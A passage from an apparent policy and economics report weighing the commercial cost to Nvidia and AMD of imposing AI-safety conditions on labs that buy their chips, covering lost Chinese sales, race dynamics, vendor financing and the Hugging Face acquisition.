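Estimates of the missed sales after mid-2025 vary widely. On the November 2025 earnings call, Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. That is twice Nvidia's Chinese revenue in the year to January 2025. Huang had a reason to choose a high number because he was trying to persuade the US government to relax its controls. The estimate also depends on Nvidia being able to sell competitive chips in China, which would require permission from the US and Chinese governments.

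Nvidia's experience with licences suggests that US permission alone was worth much less. After August 2025 Nvidia could sell H20s to some Chinese customers, but it sold almost none. By August 2026 it had shipped only a fraction of the H200s its licences allowed. US controls therefore explain the sudden loss of H20 sales in spring 2025, but the Chinese government was responsible for much of what Nvidia failed to sell later. Beijing might have been more willing to accept Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

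Nvidia was also short of supply for most of this period, so extra Chinese orders would often have displaced other sales. Its loss since mid-2025 must be between almost nothing and the $12.5 billion a quarter that Huang's estimate implies. It was probably much nearer the bottom of that range in 2026, when Nvidia could not fill the orders it had.

Reallocation would have been easier still if the US government had given more notice. Nvidia could then have stopped ordering parts for H20s and used the money and capacity for other chips.

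### Ground lost to Chinese chipmakers

The third cost, the profit lost when later sales go to rivals (S in the formula), could last much longer. A Chinese company that adapts its software to chips from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese designer, has less reason to return to Nvidia if the rules change.

Nvidia says the cost is already substantial, though it gave no figure. In its August 2026 report, it wrote that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for data-centre computing, and that this had helped competitors attract more developers and customers, which they could use to challenge it worldwide. Nvidia has an interest in making the controls look harmful, but investors can sue if it misleads them, so the claim deserves some weight.

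Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. If that is right, Chinese chipmakers had won a large part of the market while Nvidia could still sell chips with reduced performance there. VectorShift's account of the November 2025 call also attributes the missing H20 orders partly to stronger competition in China.

The Chinese chips are still much better suited to inference than to training. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that they can already handle many inference tasks. In June 2026, for example, China Mobile and Huawei tested an inference system with Ascend chips on a live telephone network. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because thousands of them must work together reliably for months.

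A state newspaper has an incentive to praise Chinese chips, which makes Chen's caution about training more credible. He also thought the Nvidia chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for only six to twelve months. Huawei's output in late 2025 was less than a twentieth of Nvidia's.

One explanation for the shift to Chinese chips is that the export controls caused much of it by keeping out the best foreign products, giving Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition, and showing Chinese companies that Washington could cut off their supply at any time. Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips had been growing quickly before the controls.

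On the other view, China would have eventually replaced Nvidia's chips whatever the United States did. The Chinese government has long wanted a domestic chip industry, and it encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips even when US-approved ones were available. It also endorsed efficiency standards that could rule out some of Nvidia's products. The strongest evidence is the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because the US government had at least partly allowed such sales and the Chinese government still prevented most of them.

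But that evidence is inconclusive, because Beijing made its decisions after three years of US controls and might have been much more relaxed about imports without them. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to AsiaOne. Most plausibly, the controls sped up a change that the Chinese government already wanted. No one knows how much they sped it up, so no one can reliably estimate Nvidia's long-term loss in dollars.

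Nvidia also reports that the complexity of the licensing rules and the chance of further ones have encouraged customers outside China to look for alternatives to American chips. A safety condition could have a similar effect. Even a lab that meets the condition might buy some chips elsewhere if it expects the supplier to add stricter terms later.

### How far this applies to a refused lab

The losses in China suggest a higher cost than a safety condition would impose, mainly because Chinese companies could do nothing to satisfy the rules. An American lab could agree to outside testing if Nvidia asked for it. If labs that accounted for 90% of the affected orders agreed, the condition would put only a tenth as much revenue at risk as a ban on sales to all the affected labs.

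The cost also depends on how much notice a supplier has. Nvidia had billions of dollars of H20 inventory and orders for parts when the government changed the rules. A supplier that sets its own condition can announce it a year ahead and apply it only to new contracts, which should avoid most write-downs.

The Chinese figures also include the effects of a hostile government. Beijing pushed buyers towards Nvidia's rivals, and in September 2025 its competition regulator made a preliminary finding against Nvidia, complaining that the company had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them the weaker chips that US law required. A lab that rejected a safety condition might complain to regulators, but it couldn't order other companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

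Other differences suggest that the Chinese case understates what a supplier would lose by refusing an American lab. A lab that Nvidia chose to refuse could buy from AMD, which Chinese buyers could not do because US law restricted both companies. The lab could also turn to custom chips, a much stronger alternative than most Chinese buyers had. S could therefore be larger for a refused American lab than it was in China.

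Nvidia could also tell its Chinese customers that it had no choice, and it publicly opposed the controls. A supplier that sets its own condition can't say it was forced to, so the buyer may resent it for longer, which would also raise S.

The AI boom is probably the biggest reason that Nvidia's losses in China understate what refusing buyers could cost a chip supplier. Nvidia lost much of its Chinese business when demand elsewhere was growing faster than it could make chips. Refusing the same sales in a slump would cost it far more.

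The revenue-share deals are evidence of how much a supplier will pay for permission to sell. Nvidia accepted a 25% tariff that it could not pass on. If the tariff applied to the full price, it cost about $600 million on the October quarter's shipments, six times the annual cost of the hypothetical 200-person review team described earlier. Nvidia could easily afford to check its buyers' safety practices. But it paid the tariff to make sales it would otherwise have lost, whereas a voluntary safety condition would put existing sales at risk.

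The Chinese losses probably overstate the cost of imposing a condition that most labs would accept, but understate the cost of refusing to sell to a frontier lab at all. Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies were $25 billion in the year to January 2025. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia hardware are worth 12 to 19 times as much, although spread over several years.

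## How much do suppliers gain from AI labs racing each other?

Chip suppliers sell more when AI labs compete closely, because a lab's position depends partly on how much computing power it has compared with its rivals. If OpenAI doubles its computing power, Anthropic and Google fall behind unless they get more too. A slower race could therefore cost suppliers far more revenue than refusing one order would.

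### Why a race sells chips

Economists model this kind of race as a contest in which each competitor's share of a prize equals its share of total spending. Suppose four labs compete for a market worth $400 billion and spend only on chips. In equilibrium, each lab spends $75 billion, or $300 billion altogether. If all four agreed to halve their spending, each would keep a quarter of the market and save $37.5 billion. But if one lab then went back to $75 billion, its share would rise from 25% to 40%. It would gain $60 billion in sales for $37.5 billion of extra chips, so the agreement would be hard to keep.

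In this model, n labs competing for a market worth R spend a total of R(n − 1)/n on chips. Two labs would spend half the value of the market, and four would spend three quarters. A supplier therefore gains from more labs in the race, which is one reason it might invest in them.

The model overstates the effect of rivalry because it assumes a market of fixed size. Better AI systems attract new users, and a lab with no competitors would still buy chips to serve them.

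A race also makes labs buy earlier. Chips are scarce and data centres take years to plan, so a lab that waits for proof of demand may find that its rivals have taken the supply. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, argues that companies should invest ahead of demand because more computing power makes them better at solving problems (Ehsan, 2026, *AMD’s Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being “Short-Sighted” About AI*).

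The largest buyers are spending quickly. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. These figures include land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. It is hard to tell how much the companies would spend without rivals, since much of the new capacity is for cloud customers who have already signed contracts. Some of those customers are themselves labs in the race.

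Nvidia gets about half its revenue from four direct customers, which account for 11% to 13% each. Because direct customers include server makers, these figures don't show how much Nvidia would lose if a particular lab slowed down. Nvidia's growth has begun to come from a wider group of buyers. In its August 2026 results, revenue from hyperscalers grew 13% on the previous quarter and revenue from other data-centre buyers grew 25%, according to Tunguz's *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*.

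### Training and serving

A condition on training would directly affect only part of this demand, because labs also need chips to run finished models for their users. In July 2026 Su expected inference to use about 60% of the world's AI computing power that year, according to 腾讯科技's *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力* (2026), which leaves about 40% for training and research. If Nvidia's new chips are split the same way, these uses accounted for about $43 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Frontier training must account for less than that, since many other companies also train models.

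Su's figure is a supplier's forecast, and the split at a frontier lab may be very different. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. These figures are old, and OpenAI now serves many more users. But the figures suggest that a limit on the largest training runs could leave most of a lab's research computing untouched.

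The boundary between training and inference is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Generating those attempts uses much the same computation as answering a user. A lab that delayed a training run could use the same Nvidia chips to serve customers, which would reduce the delay's effect on chip orders while chips are scarce.

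In the long run, though, slower training would probably reduce demand for inference too. Labs expect better models to bring in more users and harder tasks, and they order chips years ahead on that basis. So the 40% is a reasonable estimate of the share a short delay would affect, but a long slowdown could affect more.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

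On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei wanted outside assessment of models, common safety standards and coordinated international rules.

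Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves.

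Chip shares fell on the first trading day after the September essay, and much further after the Democrats won the November midterms. The September figures below come from 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). The November figures come from International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) for the two chip companies and Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026) for the Nasdaq.

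| | 14 September | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main news about AI | Amodei's call for a slowdown | Democratic gains in Congress and the states |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −9.3% |
| AMD | −4.4% | −17.3% |
| Nasdaq index | −0.6% | −5.6% |

Nvidia lost $176.6 billion in market value on 14 September. If its shares had fallen only as much as the Nasdaq, it would have lost about $29 billion, so the wider market's fall does not explain roughly $147 billion of the loss.

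The companies that buy the chips did better. Alphabet's shares rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft's 1.6% and Meta's about 1.4%, although Amazon's fell (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Investors apparently thought a slowdown would let these companies spend less and leave their suppliers with fewer orders.

Other news may also have affected share prices. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected interest rates to rise. These would explain a general fall in share prices better than they explain the difference between Nvidia and Alphabet. Investors may also have learned some of the bad news about AI earlier. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned on 8 September with a widely read warning about the risks, and Nvidia's shares fell about 5% in the four trading days before the 14th.

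Even if Amodei's essay caused the whole $147 billion loss, one day's trading can't show how much investors expected an actual slowdown to cost Nvidia, because that depends on how much the essay raised their estimate of its probability. An increase of 20 percentage points would imply an expected cost of about $735 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's value, while an increase of only 5 points would imply $2.9 trillion, or more than half its value.

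The November fall is weaker evidence about safety because investors were mainly worried about limits on building data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, for example, had promised to halt new construction there. Democrats in Congress also wanted independent testing of AI systems, but we can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the other worries using share prices. The day before, the first companies to fall hard were Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres and lost 13%, and the power company Vistra, which lost 14%. Nvidia lost only 3%, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

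The July letter and Amodei's November proposals are no better as tests. The letter asked for work on tools for slowing AI, so it had little immediate bearing on orders. The November proposals came in a month when the election, Huang's resignation and the end of Nvidia's shipments to China were also affecting chip shares.

### What Nvidia and AMD said

Huang rejected the slowdown but not every kind of safety check. On 14 September he praised Coxon's courage and said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He also said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

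At the same event, Huang suggested setting up several independent bodies to evaluate AI, modeled on financial auditors, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026). A safety condition might require similar outside testing, but Huang did not propose that Nvidia require it of its customers.

Huang became more hostile to restrictions over the next few days. On 15 September he told a conference, "We don’t need any new laws. We don’t need new regulations" (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). Amodei had argued for a slowdown on the same stage earlier that day. By 18 September Huang wanted the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), and put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero.

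Su responded to the November fall by calling the market "short-sighted" and saying she did not expect demand for AI chips to slow soon. Two days earlier, AMD had forecast that its revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that its data-centre AI revenue would more than double. Her comments give little indication of whether AMD would accept safety conditions.

Huang's statements fit Nvidia's commercial interests fairly well. Labs could have their models audited without buying fewer chips, but they would probably buy fewer if the race slowed. Huang may also believe that the risks are exaggerated, and we can't tell from his public remarks which reason matters more.

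### Would safety conditions reduce orders?

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks a real slowdown would hurt chip suppliers badly. He told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the cloud companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Those companies' profits could keep rising as their spending fell. Amazon's cash flow similarly surged after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses.

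But Luria also doubted that the labs were slowing down, since none had announced a halt to training. Nvidia later beat its August forecast for the October quarter and then raised its growth forecast, which supports his view. But customers had placed many of the orders long before September, so the results can't show what would happen if the labs did slow down.

The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposals gives a rough idea of what a modest delay would cost suppliers. Suppose orders for training chips would otherwise double every year, close to the 110% growth in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the October quarter. If every order came 60 to 90 days later, training orders at any given time would be 11% to 16% smaller. Training is about 40% of demand on Su's figure, so total orders would be 4% to 6% smaller, or about $5 billion to $7 billion a quarter for Nvidia. In a shortage,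 other customers would probably buy those chips, but a wait before every new generation of models would add up to a much longer delay.

There are also reasons to think demand would hold up. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up and would keep buying chips to do so. Before markets opened on 14 September, market watchers expected any damage to chipmakers to be mostly short-lived because demand still exceeded supply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026). If Ives is right, Nvidia's shareholders have less to fear from a slowdown, but the slowdown might also do less to make AI safer because other developers would keep advancing.

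Safety work also uses chips. For example, a lab might have a second model check its main model's answers to users. If this added 10% to the computing needed for inference, total demand would rise by 6%, enough to offset a 15% cut in training. The 10% is illustrative, and real monitoring could need much less. During a shortage, the extra work might also displace paying customers instead of adding to Nvidia's sales.

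According to 第一财经, Huang expects cybersecurity to be one of AI's next big uses, because companies will need AI to defend themselves against attacks that AI has made faster. If he is right, this demand will come from the spread of dangerous abilities, so it gives suppliers no commercial reason to hold those abilities back.

The evidence is weaker for the argument that safety conditions would preserve public support for AI. Public opposition can reduce chip sales. Voters passed most of the 41 local measures on data centres in November, and Ehsan notes that slower permits could delay AMD's deliveries to Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, opponents of data centres complain mostly about noise, water and electricity. Outside testing of AI models would not address those complaints, although it might matter more after a serious AI accident.

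All of this evidence concerns a slowdown across the industry, while a supplier's own condition would apply only to its customers. A lab worried about falling behind would probably accept outside testing if refusing meant waiting months for chips. For the same reason, it would resist a limit on its training runs unless its rivals faced the same limit. The race therefore makes it less commercially risky for Nvidia to require testing, but riskier to require a lab to slow down.

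## What happens when a supplier owns or finances its buyers?

Nvidia has become a large investor in the companies that buy its chips. It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and several neoclouds, and it has promised to cover some customers' bills if they can't pay. When a supplier uses loans, guarantees or investments to help customers pay for its products, this is called *vendor financing*. These deals give Nvidia a second set of contracts in which it could include safety conditions. They also mean that Nvidia loses money when those customers do badly.

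### The deals so far

On 26 July 2026 Nvidia held equity investments worth $99 billion, according to its quarterly report. About $48 billion was in listed companies, another $48 billion in private ones, and $3 billion in firms that finance infrastructure. The report doesn't split the total by company, and some of the money is in companies that are not major chip buyers. The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* puts Nvidia's investment in frontier labs at roughly $50 billion.

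Most of this ownership and financing is recent. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia's spending on other companies' shares rose nearly twelvefold in a year and almost matched its spending on share buybacks.

The table lists the main deals that Nvidia, AMD and their customers have announced. A *warrant* is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

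| Customer | Deal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia buys $30 billion of shares | Announced February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of rent and power payments in Ohio | Signed August 2026, nothing paid by 25 October |
| Anthropic | Nvidia buys up to $10 billion of shares | Announced November 2025 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Nvidia joined a $20 billion funding round; its own contribution is undisclosed | Completed January 2026 |
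| CoreWeave | Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares | Paid January 2026 |
| Several neoclouds | Nvidia rents up to $36 billion of capacity if nobody else does | Committed by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | AMD grants a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Granted October 2025, vests as OpenAI buys chips |
| Meta | AMD grants a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Granted February 2026, vests as Meta buys chips |

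Suppliers may end up investing much less than they first announce. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, but the investment announced five months later was $30 billion. As of July 2026, Nvidia had committed to buy another $25 billion of shares in AI labs and other private companies, subject to conditions it did not describe. In August it signed preliminary agreements with large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. That money would come from the firms, and Nvidia warned that the agreements might not lead to final contracts.

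A guarantee costs the supplier nothing unless the customer defaults. Nvidia had paid nothing on its guarantees as of 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Its maximum exposure on that date was $118 billion, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio project accounts for $105 billion of that total. The remaining $13 billion is nearly four times what Nvidia had guaranteed for its other partners in July.

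### The Ohio guarantee, step by step

The largest deal is for PORTS-Pike, a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years.

Developers borrow heavily to build data centres, and lenders want a tenant who will certainly pay the rent. OpenAI doesn't yet have a credit rating good enough to reassure them, so Nvidia is lending its own. The deal works as follows:

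1. Nvidia invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which raises the rest of the money and starts to build.
2. SB Energy finishes the first of nine data centres, which Nvidia expects in its fiscal year 2029, beginning in early 2028. OpenAI's lease on that building starts, and so does Nvidia's guarantee for it.
3. OpenAI pays SB Energy for rent and power. The building may contain only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions, so Nvidia earns revenue from equipping it.
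4. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia pays defined portions of the rent and power bills. The most it could owe rises as SB Energy completes each building, up to $105 billion for all nine, and falls as OpenAI pays its rent.
5. The guarantee ends when the lease does, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

The nine buildings will have 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. At Kress's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin systems, filling the buildings once would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in revenue and, at its October margin, $127 billion in gross profit. That profit would exceed Nvidia's loss even if OpenAI bought all the chips and then defaulted so early that Nvidia owed the full $105 billion. OpenAI would also replace the chips several times in 20 years. But OpenAI would have bought many Nvidia chips without the guarantee, so only part of this profit is a return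 on the guarantee.

Nvidia's main right in exchange is exclusivity. It also has an option to support roughly 3.8 more gigawatts at the site. Neither Nvidia's August 2026 announcement nor its quarterly report mentions a safety condition, a seat on OpenAI's board, access to information about OpenAI's models, or a veto over how OpenAI uses the computing power.

The deal could contain terms Nvidia hasn't described. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* notes that the published guarantee contract hides even the tenant's name. But a promise of outside testing would be good publicity for both companies, so they would probably have announced one. Nvidia did announce a promise to buy nothing from its rivals.

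Exclusivity could still make a later safety condition cheaper to impose because it lowers S, the profit lost when later sales go to rivals. OpenAI can't fill the Ohio campus with AMD's chips or its own. But it could move its other purchases elsewhere, and it could fairly complain if Nvidia added new terms after persuading it to accept a single supplier.

### Conditions on Nvidia's money

Nvidia sets conditions on when its own money is at risk. In November Kress said the guarantee for OpenAI would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds similarly apply only after the neocloud has secured its own financing and the capacity has been deployed and accepted.

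Some of Nvidia's partners also have to put up collateral. As of July, Nvidia had guaranteed $3.5 billion of neoclouds' lease payments, and those neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow, held by a third party, to cover part of any loss.

These terms show that Nvidia can require large customers to meet conditions before it helps them, and that customers will accept this. In one respect, they are better evidence about safety conditions than export controls are, because Nvidia chose them itself. But a finished building is easy to verify, and banks also check each project's finances because they have their own money in it. Nvidia could similarly rely on an outside tester's report to check some safety conditions, but a limit on training would require someone to monitor OpenAI's computing for years.

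A safety condition is also awkward to attach to a guarantee because the guarantee protects the landlord and its lenders. If Nvidia could cancel its guarantee when OpenAI refused testing, the landlord, SB Energy, could lose its protection because of something OpenAI did, possibly when OpenAI was already in trouble. Lenders would charge more for that risk or refuse to lend.

Nvidia would do better to attach safety conditions to money it has not yet promised. For example, the extra capacity in the Ohio option would involve about $94 billion of guarantees if Nvidia offered the same support per gigawatt as before. Nvidia could require OpenAI to accept outside testing before signing those guarantees, and SB Energy's lenders could take that requirement into account from the start. Nvidia could also set this condition before buying new shares. It has less leverage once it has paid, since a small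 shareholder usually can't make a company change its plans.

### Which customers need the money?

Vendor financing gives Nvidia the most influence over customers that can't borrow cheaply. Nvidia expects large cloud companies and others with good credit ratings to find their own land, power and buildings. It gives some of them up to a year to pay for chips, but they could easily borrow elsewhere. Safety conditions attached to financing would therefore leave out most of the large cloud companies' computing power, including what they use to train their own models.

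Neoclouds are in a weaker position. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in one week in October, while CoreWeave's bond yield rose above 15%. The same week, Dina (2026) reported in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* that Nvidia was in talks to support Firmus, a neocloud that had failed to list its shares. A company in that position would probably accept almost any reasonable condition.

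The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for these companies. Nvidia's direct support for neoclouds was nearer $47 billion, so the headline figure is somewhat misleading. It combines over $7 billion of investments with $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments, but $105 billion of that is for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, and another $20 billion is for data-centre leases that Nvidia plans to transfer to other companies.

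Most of this comes from a type of contract that Nvidia introduced in the spring of 2026. A neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent the capacity, typically for six years. This guarantee makes it easier for the neocloud to borrow money to buy chips. If the neocloud finds a customer who will pay more, it can rent to that customer instead. Nvidia then has a smaller commitment and may receive a share of the revenue.

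These contracts could partly solve the problem of the long supply chain, because they give Nvidia a direct agreement with the company that runs the chips. Nvidia could require the neocloud to rent only to labs that accept outside testing. But as Nvidia describes the agreements, the neocloud can replace Nvidia with another customer without Nvidia's consent, and Nvidia earns more when it does, whoever the customer is.

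Financing also makes it more expensive for Nvidia to refuse to sell to a neocloud. Refusing a $10 billion order costs about $0.75 billion if Nvidia can sell 90% of the chips to other customers. If the neocloud then defaults on a lease and Nvidia has guaranteed $1 billion of it, the cost more than doubles, and Nvidia may also lose its investment in the company. Nvidia can set terms for struggling neoclouds it finances, but it can't easily let them fail.

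### Shares in the supplier

AMD's deals work the other way round, by letting the buyer own part of the supplier. OpenAI has a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The first batch vests when OpenAI deploys one gigawatt of AMD's chips, and the rest vest as its purchases approach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, up to $600 for the last batch. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion. Meta's warrant is the same size and also depends on purchases of up to six gigawatts.

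In effect, AMD is offering a very large discount to two customers that could buy from Nvidia. That fits its position as a second source. The published milestones cover purchases, share prices, and technical and commercial progress, but not safety.

The warrants could still make a safety condition less risky for AMD. If OpenAI stopped buying AMD's chips because it disliked outside testing, it would lose the shares that had not yet vested, which lowers q, the chance that a buyer leaves. If OpenAI left anyway, AMD's existing shareholders would keep a larger part of the company, which would offset some of the lost profit on chips. But AMD needs these customers to prove that its chips can handle frontier work, and losing either would probably hurt its share price far more than issuing fewer shares would help it.

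### Leverage or conflict of interest?

A shareholder in an AI lab loses money if the lab causes a disaster and courts or customers punish it. Owning shares in labs therefore gives Nvidia a reason to care about their safety that an ordinary chip seller, which can find other customers, does not have. In July, about $37 billion of Nvidia's shares in listed companies were under lock-ups (temporary bans on selling), so it could not sell them quickly and would bear much of the loss if one of those companies collapsed.

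On the other hand, a supplier that owns shares in a lab also loses money if a safety condition makes the lab less valuable. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares, 17% of its profit before tax. Most were unrealised, meaning the shares had risen in value but Nvidia had not sold them. If a safety condition lowered OpenAI's value, the loss could appear in Nvidia's own results.

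To compare these effects, suppose Nvidia owns 3% of a lab worth $800 billion, a stake worth $24 billion. Nvidia also expects $100 billion of gross profit from selling chips to the lab. A disaster would wipe out both. Outside testing would reduce the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, but the delays it causes would lower the lab's value by 1% and its chip orders by 4%.

The lower risk adds 2% to the value of Nvidia's stake and the delays subtract 1%, so the stake rises by $0.24 billion. Nvidia's expected profit on chips gains 2% and loses 4%, so it falls by $2 billion. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the stake, the share of chips Nvidia can sell to others, and the cost to the lab.

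| Nvidia's stake | Chips resold to others | Cost to the lab | Change in stake | Change in chip profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 1% of its value | +$0.24 billion | −$2.00 billion | −$1.76 billion |
| 25% | None | 1% of its value | +$2.00 billion | −$2.00 billion | $0 |
| 3% | 90% | 1% of its value | +$0.24 billion | −$0.20 billion | +$0.04 billion |
| 3% | None | 5% of its value | −$0.72 billion | −$2.00 billion | −$2.72 billion |

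On these assumptions, Nvidia's stake would have to be worth twice its expected chip profit for Nvidia to gain from the condition. Its actual stakes are much smaller. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments would bring Nvidia roughly $220 billion to $360 billion of gross profit. Even if all $50 billion that Nvidia has put into frontier labs were in OpenAI, it would be only 14% to 23% of that profit. The shares may now be worth more than Nvidia paid for them, but probably not ten times more.

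The third row, where chips are scarce, is more encouraging. Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else, but it can't replace a ruined investment. Its stakes in buyers therefore matter more in a shortage, and even a small stake could make it favour testing. This would work better for a small lab than for OpenAI, whose orders are hard to redirect to other buyers.

The last row shows why ownership doesn't reliably make a supplier more cautious. If the condition costs the lab more than it saves by preventing disasters, a larger stake increases Nvidia's loss from imposing it. A limit on one lab's training runs could easily cost the lab more than it saves if rivals had no limit.

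Nvidia would lose less from such a limit because it has invested in several rival labs. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, Nvidia's stake in Anthropic might gain some of what its stake in OpenAI lost. An investor with shares in every lab could even want them all to slow down and spend less on keeping up with each other. But Nvidia would lose about 75 cents of gross profit for every dollar the labs saved on chips, so it would have to own more than 75% of the labs' equity to gain overall.

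A slump would make the conflict worse. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" if the AI boom slowed, since both its sales and its investments depend on it. The guarantees add to that exposure, because customers are most likely to default when demand for computing falls. Nvidia would lose sales, mark down its investments and pay other companies' rent at the same time, so it has more reason than before to oppose anything that might slow the boom.

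Critics call these arrangements *circular financing* because money that Nvidia invests in a customer can return to it as payment for chips. Huang has dismissed the concern, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). On the August earnings call, Kress replied that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent investors assessed each deal. Her answer addresses the risk that Nvidia is supporting projects that will never make money. Investors who check whether a lab can pay its rent have less reason to check whether its models are dangerous, unless they expect the danger to affect the lab's ability to pay.

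### Buying Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for $12.93 billion. Shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion will go towards keeping employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models.

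An owner doesn't need to negotiate safety conditions with a company it controls. Once Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could require developers to publish test results before they upload a powerful model to the site, or refuse to host models that fail the tests. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promised that Nvidia would help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, keep it open to models from every developer, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips.

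Hugging Face is a less direct test than a frontier lab would be, because its main business is distributing other people's models. But it matters for safety because many of those models have *open weights*, so anyone can download and run them. The developer can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have copies.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to want open models to keep spreading. It told investors in August that demand for them promotes the use of its products, and that restrictions on its support for other companies' models could seriously affect its business. A company that can't afford to train its own model can still download one and buy or rent chips to run it. Strict rules on Hugging Face would reduce that demand or send developers to another site, where a rival's chips might be easier to use.

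## How much can suppliers see of where their chips go?

A supplier can hold a buyer to a condition only if it knows that the buyer has its chips. Nvidia knows who paid each invoice, but it can lose track of a chip when a server maker or distributor resells it, when a cloud company rents it out, or when someone smuggles it. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that following chips through this supply chain was difficult (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

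### Resale

When Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, it knows what kind it sold, how many, and where it delivered them. It usually knows about the largest end customers too, because they share their forecasts with it. It knows less about the rest and can only estimate, for example, how much of its Taiwanese revenue comes from end customers outside Taiwan.

The server maker knows who bought the finished machine and where it went. If the buyer was a distributor, the distributor may be the only one who knows who bought it next. Neither Nvidia nor the server maker can tell from its own sales records who ultimately owns the final buyer, or whether the machine will stay where that buyer installed it.

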